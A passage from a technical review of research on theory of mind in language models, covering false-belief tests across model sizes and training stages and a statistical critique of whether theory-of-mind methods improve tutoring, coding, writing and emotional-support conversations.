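log odds = log *p*(garage) − log *p*(fridge),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each word as the continuation. A model that is sensitive to David's knowledge should have higher log odds when he missed the move. For each model, Trott and colleagues tested whether a regression predicted the log odds better when it included what David saw. After Holm's correction, 14 of the 41 models (34%) were significantly sensitive, all in the right direction.

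The other 27 models may also be sensitive, because a small effect is hard to detect with 12 stories. The 34% also depends on which models are in the sample. When the researchers tested seven more models, five of them with at least 70 billion parameters, all seven were sensitive.

A model can be sensitive and still get many answers wrong. The models' average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best model reached 74.5%. In the earlier experiment, 613 people each completed one passage, and 82.7% were right. The 8-point gap between people and the best model is about 2.3 standard errors if all the passages are independent, and fewer if they are not. A regression gives better evidence that the models fall short. For every model, what David saw helped to predict people's answers even after controlling for the model's log odds.

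In a regression on model size, amount of training text and instruction training, accuracy rose by 8 points (standard error 2) for every tenfold increase in parameters, or about 2.4 points per doubling. This trend may not continue at larger sizes. The best model, OLMo 2 13B, had only 13 billion parameters, and none of the seven additional models scored above 73.4%.

Neither the amount of text nor instruction training had a significant effect, but this is weak evidence that they don't matter. The amount of text differs mainly between model families, so its effect is hard to separate from other differences between them. Sentence completion may also disadvantage instruction-trained models. When Trott and colleagues rephrased the passages as questions, the 21 instruction-trained models improved from 59.4% to 62% on average (p = 0.03). The regression also treats the 41 models as independent, although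 models in the same family tend to give similar answers, so the standard error of 2 points is probably too small.

A different task shows a similar effect of size. In stories by Steele and colleagues, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them painting. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed to track what Carol saw, while three with about 7 billion succeeded. The smaller Qwen2.5 model got 87% right, but its accuracy was 28 points higher when the painter Carol saw went last, so it was partly repeating the last colour mentioned. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors on 60 passages. Failures of small open models are therefore poor evidence about the limits of larger ones.

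### What regression over many models adds

Suppose a base model scores 60% and its instruction-trained version scores 70%. The standard error of that difference measures how much it might change with different questions, but not with different models. A regression over many models and questions can estimate the average effect of instruction training, its uncertainty, and whether the effect depends on the type of question. It can also hold model size constant if the sample contains enough models of different sizes with and without the training.

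Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, used this approach with 17 open-weight models on the same 192 passages. If *p* is the probability of a correct answer, their regression is

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = α + β₁·size + β₂·training + β₃·belief + β₄·wording + interactions + *u*.

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which is zero when the probability of a correct answer is 50%. "Training" separates base, instruction-trained and reasoning models, "belief" separates true-belief from false-belief passages, and "wording" separates "thinks" from "goes to get". The interactions allow each effect to depend on the others, so size can help on one kind of passage and hurt on another. The last term, *u*, gives each model family its own starting level. Without it, a family that does well for reasons other than size could distort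 the estimated effect of size.

The regression is Bayesian, so it produces a 95% credible interval for each coefficient, meaning that the coefficient has a 95% probability of lying in that interval, given the data and the regression's assumptions. Bayesian models with several levels are also useful when some tests are short. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) illustrates this with a simulated comparison of two models on three tests, in which prior information about the tests reduces the noise from the one with few questions.

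This regression has no term for the 12 stories, so it treats the 16 versions of a story as independent, and its intervals are probably too narrow. It also can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as the quality of the pretraining text.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that each additional billion parameters raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.05, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.07. At that rate, 10 billion more parameters would raise a model's chance of answering correctly from 50% to about 62%. But larger models improved only on false-belief passages and did worse on true-belief ones.

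### The effect of the word "thinks"

Much of this pattern depends on the last sentence of the passage. Models are more likely to name the original place when the passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" than when it ends with "David goes to get the wine from the", which raises accuracy when David has a false belief and lowers it when he has a true one. The table shows accuracy for the four sizes of OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, at the end of the main stage of pretraining. Each figure covers 48 passages.

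| Passage | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25.0% | 4.2% | 54.2% | 83.3% |
| False belief, "thinks" | 29.2% | 56.2% | 93.8% | 97.9% |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 77.1% | 100% | 89.6% | 75.0% |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75.0% | 68.8% | 18.8% | 35.4% |

With the word "thinks", the 13B model did very well on false beliefs, but it named the wrong place 81% of the time when David had watched Marta move the wine. Testing only false beliefs with this wording would therefore make it seem that the model had nearly mastered the task.

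Scale hurts true-belief performance, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues say, but this can mislead. Larger models name the original place more often in general, but they also distinguish better between passages in which David saw the move and ones in which he didn't. One measure of this is how much more often a model names the original place in false-belief passages than in true-belief ones. Averaged over both wordings, the difference is 3 points for the 1B model, 15 for 7B, 28 for 13B and 46 for 32B.

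However, the same passages can produce different rankings. Overall, the 32B model scores 73% in this table and the 13B model scores 64%, but in the experiment by Trott and colleagues no model scored higher than OLMo 2 13B. The two groups calculated word probabilities differently and used different versions of the models, so small differences between models' scores are not very informative here.

The effect of "thinks" may come from how people use the word. Someone who is sure that the wine is in the fridge would usually say that David knows it is there, so "David thinks" suggests that he may be wrong. A model could learn this association from ordinary text. Trott and colleagues found that people show the same bias, about as strongly as the median model.

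Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested the association inside OLMo 2 7B Instruct. They measured how the model's internal activity differed between matching passages with "thinks" and "goes to get", then added that difference to its activity on passages from other stories. On "goes to get" passages, this raised false-belief accuracy and lowered true-belief accuracy, as the word "thinks" does. Subtracting the difference on "thinks" passages had the opposite effects. This is good evidence that the wording changes this model's answers, but they ran this test on only one model.

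Instruction training and reasoning training affected the wording bias in opposite ways. Instruction training gave an extra benefit of 0.37 in log-odds (interval 0.02 to 0.72) on false-belief passages with "goes to get", where base models were weak. The interval barely excludes zero and is probably too narrow, so the benefit could be due to chance. However, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, also found that OLMo 2 13B improved markedly on these passages during post-training, while its accuracy on "thinks" passages hardly changed.

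Reasoning training worsened the weakness on false-belief "goes to get" passages by 1.09 in log-odds relative to its effect elsewhere (interval 0.24 to 1.93). This estimate comes from at most four reasoning models in two families. It is based on next-word probabilities, so the models couldn't write out any reasoning. It therefore doesn't contradict de Haan and colleagues' finding that Claude is more reliable on altered stories when it reasons first.

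### When sensitivity to belief appears

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. Researchers can use them to study the effect of more text without changing the model's size or design. Rivière and colleagues did this with three OLMo 2 models and several Pythia models, again on the 192 passages. Pythia's developers trained every model on about 300 billion tokens, while OLMo 2's developers used 4 to 5 trillion in the main stage of pretraining.

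The Pythia models stayed at chance, even at 12 billion parameters. The smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion parameters, also improved little, despite seeing far more text than they did. Only the 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models rose above chance, and only late in pretraining. The regression supports this pattern, with a significant interaction between model size and amount of text (p < 0.001). This could explain why Trott and colleagues found no effect of text alone, since their regression did not include this interaction and their sample had many small models.

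The p-value overstates the certainty because the data come from a handful of models, with one training run each, answering the same passages at every checkpoint. Pythia and OLMo 2 also differ in other ways besides the amount of training text. The improvement late in training within individual OLMo 2 models is better evidence that the amount of text matters, though the training settings also change during the run.

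Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that OLMo 2 7B passed 80% on a broad test of English grammar within 25 billion tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to stay consistently above chance on the false-belief test. Its false-belief accuracy also rose and fell between checkpoints, while its grammar scores stayed stable. Testing a single checkpoint can therefore mislead about the effect of more text.

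The 13B model's late progress is also less impressive because it may partly reflect a growing tendency to name the original place. Rivière and colleagues found that the model's accuracy on false-belief "goes to get" passages rose suddenly just as its accuracy on true-belief "thinks" passages dropped. Such a tendency would produce both changes. It can't be the whole explanation, because at the end of this stage the model still got about 90% of the true-belief "goes to get" passages right.

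To test whether the model was following the story, the researchers added sentences about plain facts, such as "At the end of the story, the wine was in the" and "The person who moved the wine to the fridge was". The 13B model learned to complete the location sentences earlier than the false-belief passages, and it scored higher on the location sentences. This order is consistent with belief tracking depending on event tracking, but location questions are also easier, so it doesn't prove that one ability builds on the other.

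Other answers suggested that the model understood the story poorly. When asked who had put the wine in the garage, it tended to name Marta instead of David. When the passage ended with "Marta thinks the wine is in the", it tended to choose the garage, although she had moved the wine to the fridge herself. This tendency was stronger when David had missed the move, which should not affect what Marta believes. The model can therefore answer correctly about David partly because the story contains someone who is mistaken and the last sentence contains "thinks", without tracking whose belief the sentence is about.

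### Changing the pretraining text

None of these comparisons shows which kinds of text help. Fiction might, because its characters often misunderstand each other, but developers rarely vary the share of fiction while keeping everything else the same. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers almost never pretrain language models on large volumes of stories, and it lists the effect of stories in pretraining as a research gap. In the only example it found, researchers continued pretraining small, older models on Irish and Gaelic folktales to classify the type of tale and the narrator's gender.

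No published experiment appears to have changed the pretraining text of a large language model and then measured theory of mind. Hu and colleagues propose training models on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe". The idea comes from research on children, whose understanding of beliefs is linked to how often they hear such words. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest removing Sally-Anne-type stories from the training text to test whether models learn a stereotyped response from them.

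Either experiment would take a lot of compute to do well. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model showed almost no sensitivity to belief after 4 trillion tokens, so an experiment with small models might find no difference because none of them could do the task. A convincing version would probably need models of at least 7 billion parameters, trillions of tokens, and several training runs for each version of the text. Continuing the pretraining of an existing checkpoint on different kinds of text would take much less compute, but it could only show how the added text affects a model that has already learned from earlier text.

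## Four methods tested in conversations about mathematics, physics, morals, code and documents

Nearly all the experiments so far asked models about characters in a story or a transcript. People who use chatbots seldom do that. They want help with a calculation or a draft, and theory of mind would help a model work out what they already know and what they forgot to mention. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested whether methods that raise scores on stories also improve conversations of this kind. (This is a different paper from the one by Gong, Li and colleagues on reasoning effort.)

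They describe each reply as two steps. Given the task *T* and the conversation so far, *D*, the model first infers the user's mental state *z* and then writes a reply *u*:

*z* ~ *P*(*z* | *D*, *T*), then *u* ~ π(*u* | *D*, *T*, *z*).

The experiments on mathematics, physics, morals, code and documents score only the final answer, program or document. They don't check *z*, so a model could understand users better and still get the same score. The study also covers emotional support, where there is no single right answer.

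### Turning story methods into conversation methods

Gong and colleagues reviewed 14 methods and left out those, such as PercepToM, that rely on outside software. They chose four of the rest: Foresee and Reflect (FaR), perspective-taking (PT, based on SimToM), supervised fine-tuning on ExploreToM, and reinforcement learning. They applied the first three to GPT-4o and all four to Llama-3.1-8B, both models from 2024, for a total of seven variants.

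The original FaR prompt had GPT-4 predict what the characters in a story would do next. The new prompt has the model work out the goal behind the user's question, predict misunderstandings and follow-up questions, and decide what extra information to include.

The PT prompt tells the model to consider how much the user knows, why they are asking, what they assume and what they lack, and then to fit the answer to that person. Unlike SimToM, the original method of Wilf and colleagues, it deletes nothing. In a chat there is usually nothing to delete, since the user has read the whole conversation. The new prompt keeps SimToM's idea but loses the filtering, which seems to have produced most of the gain on stories.

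Both prompts also describe the analysis as an internal thought process, and the PT prompt includes an instruction not to show the thinking. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B have no separate reasoning stage, so if they follow the prompts, they write no analysis. The prompts are therefore similar to the general instruction used in the SimpleToM experiments, to consider everyone's mental state. That instruction had no significant effect on GPT-4o.

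For fine-tuning, Gong and colleagues replaced the main character's name in ExploreToM's stories with "I". In their example, the narrator puts a letter opener in a hotel desk and leaves the lobby, and Liam moves the letter opener. The question begins "In which room does I think that Liam will search", and the correct output is "hotel lobby". The replacement is crude, since the same person is "I" in one sentence and "she" in the next. More importantly, the model is still trained to give very short answers about stories, and the training examples include no user who needs help.

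The reinforcement learning follows the recipe of Lu and colleagues, with Hi-ToM and ExploreToM stories converted in the same way.

### Did the adapted methods still help with stories?

If the adapted methods don't raise scores on stories, the conversations can't show whether such gains carry over. Gong and colleagues checked this on first-person versions of Hi-ToM (1,200 questions) and ToMi (5,994 questions), and concluded that the methods improve both models. The Hi-ToM results, with changes in percentage points, are:

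| Model | Before | FaR | PT | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.5% | 38.8% (+5.3) | 37.5% (+4.0) | 38.1% (+4.6) |
| GPT-4o | 49.0% | 50.7% (+1.7) | 51.3% (+2.3) | 52.0% (+3.0) |

In an unpaired test, Llama's three gains have p-values of 0.007, 0.04 and 0.02, and GPT-4o's have p-values of 0.41, 0.25 and 0.15. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the sample size of 1,200 again matches Hi-ToM's two copies of the same 600 questions, and this repetition could multiply the standard errors by up to √2. A paired test would reduce them. After adjusting for both effects, using Wang's estimate for paired comparisons, Llama's gains are still 2.1 to 2.7 standard errors and GPT-4o's are at most 1.4. So Llama probably improved a little, and GPT-4o may not have improved at all.

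Both models scored lower on ToMi with perspective-taking. Llama fell from 60.5% to 58.0%, a statistically significant drop even in an unpaired test (p = 0.004). GPT-4o's drop from 74.3% to 73.4% was not significant (p = 0.28).

Fine-tuning was also much less effective than in the original work, where Sclar and colleagues raised the Hi-ToM score of a Llama model of the same size by 29 points, about six times the gain here. Gong and colleagues list 1,200 questions in their first-person ExploreToM set, while Sclar and colleagues used 79,700, which may explain the difference.

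The exception is reinforcement learning, which raised Llama's ToMi score from 60.5% to 80.6%, a gain of almost 25 standard errors. ToMi closely resembles the training stories, but this is the only variant with a large gain that can be tested for transfer to conversation.

### ChatBench: exam questions asked by people

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam into conversations. Each participant saw a question and chatted with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B to find the answer. In one question, they had to identify which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 does not become 500 when rounded to the nearest hundred. Participants could not copy and paste the question, so they had to put it in their own words.

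Users often left something out. Only 34% of the conversations matched the exam format, in which the user repeats the question almost exactly, the model answers, and the user submits that answer. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which the user finished with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own. GPT-4o had given the right answer in 36% of these conversations, a wrong one in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. In 69% of them, the user's first message was not a close rephrasing of the question. A model that identified what was missing and asked for it could have led some of these users to the right answer, so ChatBench is a sensible place to look for benefits from theory of mind.

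Gong and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated users. Chang and colleagues had built such a simulator from GPT-4o. It receives the exam question, writes an opening message, and after each reply either continues the conversation or submits an answer. Before training, the simulator answered correctly too often because it didn't reproduce people's mistakes. Fine-tuning it on real conversations raised the correlation between simulated and real accuracy per question from 0.41 to 0.63 with GPT-4o as the chatbot, and from 0.39 to 0.65 with Llama.

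The next table compares three accuracies, in percent, for the unmodified models. The first two come from Chang and colleagues, and the third is the baseline Gong and colleagues measured.

| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o: alone | GPT-4o: real users | GPT-4o: simulated users | Llama: alone | Llama: real users | Llama: simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 95 | 99 | 92 | 93.2 | 88 | 86 | 85.2 |
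| High-school mathematics | 95 | 85 | 70 | 80.3 | 64 | 62 | 64.6 |
| College mathematics | 38 | 73 | 52 | 69.2 | 41 | 46 | 44.5 |
| Moral reasoning | 84 | 72 | 79 | 76.2 | 49 | 72 | 72.3 |
| Physics | 84 | 97 | 84 | 88.5 | 62 | 67 | 74.8 |

GPT-4o's accuracy in college mathematics was 21 points lower with real users than when it worked alone, but only about 4 points lower with simulated users. The simulated users evidently communicated better or knew more than the real ones, so a method that improves understanding of the user has less room to raise accuracy. It has even less room with Llama, which is limited mainly by its mathematical ability and was about as accurate with users as alone, or more accurate.

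### Overall scores barely moved

Nearly all of the scores that Gong and colleagues report are exact fractions of ten conversations per question, so they appear to have run 3,960 conversations for each variant. The changes from the unmodified models, in percentage points, are:

| Variant | Elementary | High school | College | Moral | Physics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, FaR | +1.37 | −0.27 | +2.37 | −4.64 | +0.48 | −0.40 |
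| Llama, PT | −1.37 | −1.22 | −1.31 | −2.98 | −0.71 | −1.53 |
| Llama, fine-tuning | −2.11 | −1.96 | +3.69 | +1.19 | −6.55 | −1.76 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | +0.63 | −3.12 | −1.05 | −1.07 | +1.67 | −0.57 |
| GPT-4o, FaR | −1.58 | −0.43 | +0.26 | +4.29 | −0.95 | +0.25 |
| GPT-4o, PT | −1.16 | −1.79 | −2.10 | +2.62 | −0.95 | −0.55 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuning | +0.42 | −1.27 | +1.32 | +2.74 | −1.78 | +0.13 |

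None of the seven overall changes is a significant gain. The largest gain, 0.25 points for GPT-4o with FaR, comes entirely from moral reasoning. Its accuracy on the other four subjects combined fell by 0.8 points.

The results also make a useful effect unlikely. For reinforcement learning, the 95% interval for the overall change on these 396 questions runs, at its widest, from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 1.4. The widest interval assumes as much randomness between conversations as the scores allow. The same method added 20 points on ToMi, so the small change here is good evidence that the ToMi gain is of little use in these conversations. The results don't show why. The training may have taught the model about stories rather than minds, or the simulated users may have had so few misunderstandings that even real theory of mind would not have helped.

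GPT-4o hardly improved on the stories, so it had little gain to carry over to conversations. Its conversation scores therefore provide little evidence about whether better theory of mind would help, and more about whether these particular prompts and training data are worth using.

One printed case suggests why the prompts might not help. A simulated user wrote only "slapped a bug off", apparently a fragment of a question about whether the act was morally wrong. One version of GPT-4o offered to answer questions about bugs, another advised cleaning the area and checking for bites, and a third recommended insect repellent and window screens. None of the four versions addressed whether slapping the bug was wrong. In a similar case about photographs in an art gallery, Gong and colleagues credit the prompts with making the model a "proactive listener". But guessing more about what a user wants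 helps only if the guesses are right, and in the bug case a short clarifying question would have been more useful than a longer list.

### What change could each subject reveal?

The scores for individual subjects are much less certain than the overall scores, because each subject has only 38 to 95 questions. The next table gives the smallest change from Llama's scores that a test would detect 80% of the time. It assumes ten conversations per question. It also assumes that differences between questions account for about half of the variance in right and wrong answers, which is roughly what Chang and colleagues' standard errors for Llama alone imply.

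| Subject | Questions | Treated as separate samples | Same questions, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 95 | 11 points | 3.2 points |
| High-school mathematics | 95 | 14 points | 4.3 points |
| College mathematics | 38 | 24 points | 7.1 points |
| Moral reasoning | 84 | 14 points | 4.3 points |
| Physics | 84 | 14 points | 4.2 points |
| All subjects | 396 | 6.7 points | 2.0 points |

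The last column shows the best case, in which a method changes the accuracy on every question by the same amount. If the method helps with some questions and harms others, the smallest detectable change is larger.

No change in any subject reaches the size in the third column, which is for the kind of test Gong and colleagues used. In physics or moral reasoning, such a test would miss a true 10-point improvement about half the time. The lack of significant gains in single subjects is therefore weak evidence that the methods have no effect there.

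### Thirty-five comparisons and one significant result

Testing seven variants in five subjects gives 35 comparisons. For each, Gong and colleagues calculated two one-sided p-values, one for the variant being better and one for it being worse. Checking both against 0.05 gives each comparison a 10% chance of a false positive. If no method had any effect, about 3.5 comparisons would be significant on average, and the chance of at least one would be 97% if the comparisons were independent.

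The only loss with a p-value below 0.05 was the fine-tuned Llama's 6.55-point drop in physics (one-sided p = 0.04). The equivalent two-sided p-value is 0.08, so the drop would not be significant in a standard two-sided test, even without correcting for multiple comparisons. Both p-values are far above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0014 for 35 comparisons.

One false alarm is not surprising when 3.5 are expected. If the comparisons were independent, there would be one or none about 12% of the time, and tests that ignore shared questions produce fewer false alarms than their nominal rate.

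The paper's main text uses the word "significant" more loosely than its appendix. It describes three GPT-4o variants as having significant boosts in moral reasoning, but the one-sided p-values are 0.06 for FaR, 0.20 for PT and 0.20 for fine-tuning. It also calls Llama's overall declines with PT and fine-tuning significant, though the p-values are 0.18 and 0.09. "Significant" seems to mean "large" here, because the same section opens by saying that no method produced a statistically significant improvement.

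All three GPT-4o variants improved on moral questions, but these gains are not three independent pieces of evidence, because all three comparisons use the same run of the unmodified model. If that run scored low by chance, every variant would look better. With Llama, FaR and PT lowered the moral score.

### The variants answered the same questions

For ChatBench, Gong and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney U test, which pools the question scores of two variants, ranks them, and checks whether one variant's scores tend to rank higher. The test treats the two sets of scores as unrelated, even though both variants answered the same questions (84 in physics). This can make it less powerful than a paired test, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test they used for the emotional-support conversations.

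Another problem is that the test compares ranks, so its p-values do not test the changes in average accuracy printed beside them. In 15 of the 35 comparisons, 12 of them in elementary and high-school mathematics, the average changed in one direction and the test result pointed in the other. For example, the fine-tuned Llama lost 2.11 points in elementary mathematics, yet the test result was closer to a significant improvement (p = 0.08) than to a significant decline. A likely explanation is that the variant answered more questions correctly every time but did much worse on a few others, which lowers the average more than the ranks.

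The physics result looks different once one takes the shared questions into account. The scores correspond to 628 correct conversations out of 840 for the unmodified Llama and 573 for the fine-tuned one. If every conversation had the same chance of success, the difference would have a standard error of

√(0.748 × 0.252/840 + 0.682 × 0.318/840) = 0.022,

or 2.2 points. Differences in difficulty between the questions can only make this smaller, since a question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong adds no randomness. The loss is thus at least three standard errors, with a p-value of 0.003 or lower. Whether it would survive the Bonferroni correction depends on how much lower, but the fine-tuned model probably did do worse on these 84 questions.

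That is a narrower claim than saying the model got worse at physics. If the loss comes from a handful of questions, another 84 questions might show no loss. Apparently only one Llama was fine-tuned, and a second training run could have turned out differently. Still, some loss would not be surprising, since fine-tuning on such stories also damaged other abilities in experiments by Sclar and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues.

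The same calculation does not show that the gain in college mathematics is statistically significant. Llama was right in 183 of 380 conversations after fine-tuning, compared with 169 before it. The standard error of this 3.69-percentage-point gain could be as large as 3.6 points, which would give a p-value of 0.31.

### What the volatility shows

Gong and colleagues present the contrast between college mathematics and physics as a sign that the methods are unpredictable. If the methods really helped in some subjects and harmed in others, the same subjects would gain and lose if someone repeated the experiment. Random variation also produces gains in some subjects and losses in others, but which subjects gain and which lose changes from run to run.

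Telling the two apart requires testing the difference between the changes. For the fine-tuned Llama, the change in college mathematics was 10.2 points better than the change in physics. With the largest possible standard error, 4.2 points, that gives a p-value of about 0.016. But this pair was the most extreme of 70 possible pairs, ten pairs of subjects for each of seven variants. Among 70 pairs, we would expect about one p-value this low by chance.

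The table doesn't establish that any of these methods helps with one subject and hurts another, or that their effects are uniform, because the individual subjects have too few questions. The physics loss is the only change that stands out. It is a reason to check a fine-tuned model for damage, but not to think that theory-of-mind training and physics conflict.

A second run of the unmodified model on all 396 questions would have been an easy control, because it would have shown how much subject scores vary between runs of the same model. The question-by-question scores would also allow paired tests without new conversations, and Gong and colleagues say that their code and data are public.

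### Code and documents

The other conversations use tasks from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o-mini plays a user who knows what they want but reveals it gradually. In the document task, the user has a summary of a published article and asks for help writing the full article. The score is BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the final document shares with the original article. In the coding task, the user asks for a program, and the score is the share of final programs that pass a set of tests. Gong and colleagues used 100 tasks of each kind.

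No change in either direction was statistically significant. On documents, every Llama variant scored below the unmodified model. Reinforcement learning lowered the score most, by about 0.027 on BLEU's scale from 0 to 1 (one-sided p = 0.07). With GPT-4o, PT and fine-tuning raised the score slightly, and FaR lowered it slightly.

BLEU is also a strange measure of whether a model understood the user, because many good articles fit the same summary. A model that wrote exactly what the user wanted in different words would get a low score.

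On code, six of the seven variants passed fewer tests than the unmodified models. The exception, Llama with reinforcement learning, gained 0.01, or one program out of 100. The fine-tuned Llama lost about four programs. Gong and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which compares the numbers of passes and failures. Like the Mann-Whitney test, it ignores that the variants attempted the same tasks. McNemar's test accounts for this and would have suited the data better, but the loss of four programs would not have been significant under it. Even if those were the only programs whose outcome changed, the exact p-value would be 0.125.

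The reported effect sizes imply that Llama passed roughly a quarter of the coding tasks. At that pass rate, an unpaired comparison on 100 tasks can reliably detect only a change of about 17 percentage points. The coding results therefore rule out only a large improvement. Six declines out of seven aren't evidence of harm either, because each model's variants are compared with the same baseline run, as they are on ChatBench.

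### Training on conversations instead

One could suspect that these tasks are simply insensitive, so that nothing done to a small model would raise its score. The original CollabLLM experiments suggest otherwise. Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the conversations themselves, with no theory-of-mind stories, and rewarded each reply for how the rest of the conversation turned out. For a reply *m* in a conversation where the user has a goal *g*, the reward is

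reward(*m*) = E[*R*(whole conversation | *g*)],

where E is an average over several simulated continuations and

*R* = task success − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + a judge's rating.

A clarifying question gets no reward by itself under this scheme, but it gets a high reward if the user's answer leads to a better document later. The token count covers what the user has to read and write, so needless questions lower the reward. Another language model acts as the judge and rates qualities such as how engaging the conversation is.

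The best trained version for each task raised BLEU from 32.2 to 38.5 (on a scale of 0 to 100) and the coding pass rate from 9.3% to 14.0%. With only a prompt encouraging the model to ask follow-up questions, the scores were 35.0 and 11.0%. If all 600 of Wu and colleagues' coding problems counted towards the score, the trained model's gain over the unmodified one has an unpaired p-value of about 0.01. Its lead of 3 percentage points over the prompt has a p-value of 0.12, so the evidence that training beats prompting is weaker on code.

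GPT-4o-mini simulated the user in both training and testing, so the model could have adapted to its particular behavior. But Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write documents with the help of different models. With the trained model, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and people spent 10.4% less time, so the benefit probably doesn't depend entirely on the simulator.

CollabLLM doesn't test theory of mind directly, and its model may have learned a general habit of asking questions without forming any view of what the user believes. *Beyond Words* (2026) comes closer by treating theory of mind as detecting and resolving differences between what a user believes and the actual state of a task. On its test, SynchToM, 11 leading models often failed to identify the gap in a user's understanding that was preventing success. Its training data connect the user's beliefs to the state of the task as an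 interaction unfolds, and reinforcement learning on these data improved the model's reasoning about users and its task performance.

This result is compatible with the near-zero change on ChatBench after reinforcement learning on stories. A Sally-Anne story requires the model only to report a false belief, but when a user has a false belief, the model has to notice it without being asked and then act on it. The ExploreToM and Hi-ToM questions don't train either of these steps.

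## The same methods in emotional support, and what people noticed

Emotional support has no single correct response, but understanding another person's state of mind should matter a great deal in it. Gong and colleagues tested the same seven variants on 300 conversations each from MentalChat16K, a counselling dataset, and Emotional-Support-Conversation (ESC), which Siyang Liu and colleagues published in 2021. Every conversation received scores out of ten for listening, empathy, safety, open-mindedness, clarity, ethics and a holistic approach, and the overall score is the average of these seven.

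The table shows the unmodified models' scores and how each method changed them. FaR is the Foresee and Reflect prompt, and PT is the perspective-taking prompt. An asterisk marks a one-sided p-value below 0.05.

| Variant | MentalChat16K: overall | Empathy | Ethics | ESC: overall | Empathy | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.37 | 7.04 | 5.85 | 7.45 | 7.29 | 5.92 |
| FaR | +0.02 | +0.10\* | −0.13 | +0.05 | +0.06 | +0.14\* |
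| PT | +0.12\* | +0.20\* | −0.05 | +0.08\* | +0.16\* | +0.16\* |
| Fine-tuning | −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.27\* | −0.06\* | +0.02 | −0.16\* |
| Reinforcement learning | +0.01 | +0.10\* | −0.35\* | −0.06\* | +0.09\* | −0.40\* |
| GPT-4o | 7.37 | 6.52 | 6.24 | 7.36 | 6.73 | 6.11 |
| FaR | +0.21\* | +0.33\* | +0.18\* | +0.18\* | +0.19\* | +0.21\* |
| PT | +0.21\* | +0.39\* | +0.04 | +0.06\* | +0.16\* | +0.09 |
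| Fine-tuning | +0.03 | +0.04 | +0.23\* | +0.11\* | +0.14\* | +0.14\* |

Both prompts raised GPT-4o's overall score on MentalChat16K from 7.37 to 7.58 (p < 0.001 for both). Reinforcement learning left Llama's overall score there almost unchanged because gains in listening and clarity offset a 0.35-point drop in ethics.

A reply scores well on "ethics" if it makes clear that it only offers information and, in complex cases, directs the user to professional help. Several people in the user study found it inappropriate or "overkill" when a model strongly suggested professional help just because they had mentioned feeling down. A lower ethics score is therefore not always worse for the user, though it could be for someone in serious danger. Gong and colleagues warn that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can increase ethical risks, but their data support this only for Llama, since fine-tuning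 raised GPT-4o's ethics score on both datasets.

### Why such small changes are significant

Gong and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a paired test. For each conversation, it takes the difference between the variant's score and the unmodified model's. It then ranks the differences by size, ignoring their sign, and adds up the ranks of the gains. If the method had no effect, gains and losses would be equally likely at every rank. With *n* nonzero differences, the sum would then average *n*(*n* + 1)/4, with a standard deviation of

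√(*n*(*n* + 1)(2*n* + 1)/24).

If the method had no effect, the ranks of the gains among 300 differences would add up to 22,575 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1,504. The effect size for GPT-4o with FaR on MentalChat16K implies a *z* of about 7.9. If few conversations tied, the ranks of the gains therefore made up about 76% of the sum of all ranks.

The effect sizes also suggest that the differences in GPT-4o's overall scores had a standard deviation of about 0.45 points. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.45/√300 = 0.026. The smallest reliably detectable gain is 2.8 times that, or about 0.07 points on a ten-point scale.

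ChatBench was much less sensitive because it had fewer questions per subject, an unpaired test and only right-or-wrong results. A slightly better reply can raise a score out of ten, but it changes a right-or-wrong result only if it changes the user's final answer. GPT-4o's gain of 0.21 is 2.3% of the range from 1 to 10. The equivalent gain on ChatBench, 2.3 percentage points, would probably not have been significant even with all 396 questions, because an unpaired test would reliably detect only a true gain of almost 7 points or more.

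The large difference in sensitivity between the two kinds of experiment weakens one of Gong and colleagues' main conclusions, that the methods help with emotional support but not with tasks that have a definite goal. The same small benefit could be statistically significant in one kind of experiment but not in the other.

Chance alone doesn't explain the emotional-support results. Seven variants, seven qualities and two datasets give 98 comparisons. Testing each one for a gain and for a loss at the 5% level should produce about ten false positives by chance, but Gong and colleagues found 50 significant gains and 10 significant losses. Five of the nine significant changes in overall scores remain significant after Holm's correction with two-sided p-values, and all five are gains. The two large falls in Llama's ethics score after reinforcement learning would also remain significant after a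 correction for all 98 comparisons, but both apparently come from a single training run.

The changes are still not large. A gain of 0.21 in the average of seven scores adds about 1.5 points to their sum, equivalent to one quality rising by a point in every conversation and a second doing so in half of them. GPT-4o's holistic score rose by only 0.01 points after fine-tuning, yet this gain was statistically significant. The test compares ranks, so it can detect a consistent pattern even when the average hardly changes.

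### Who gave the ratings?

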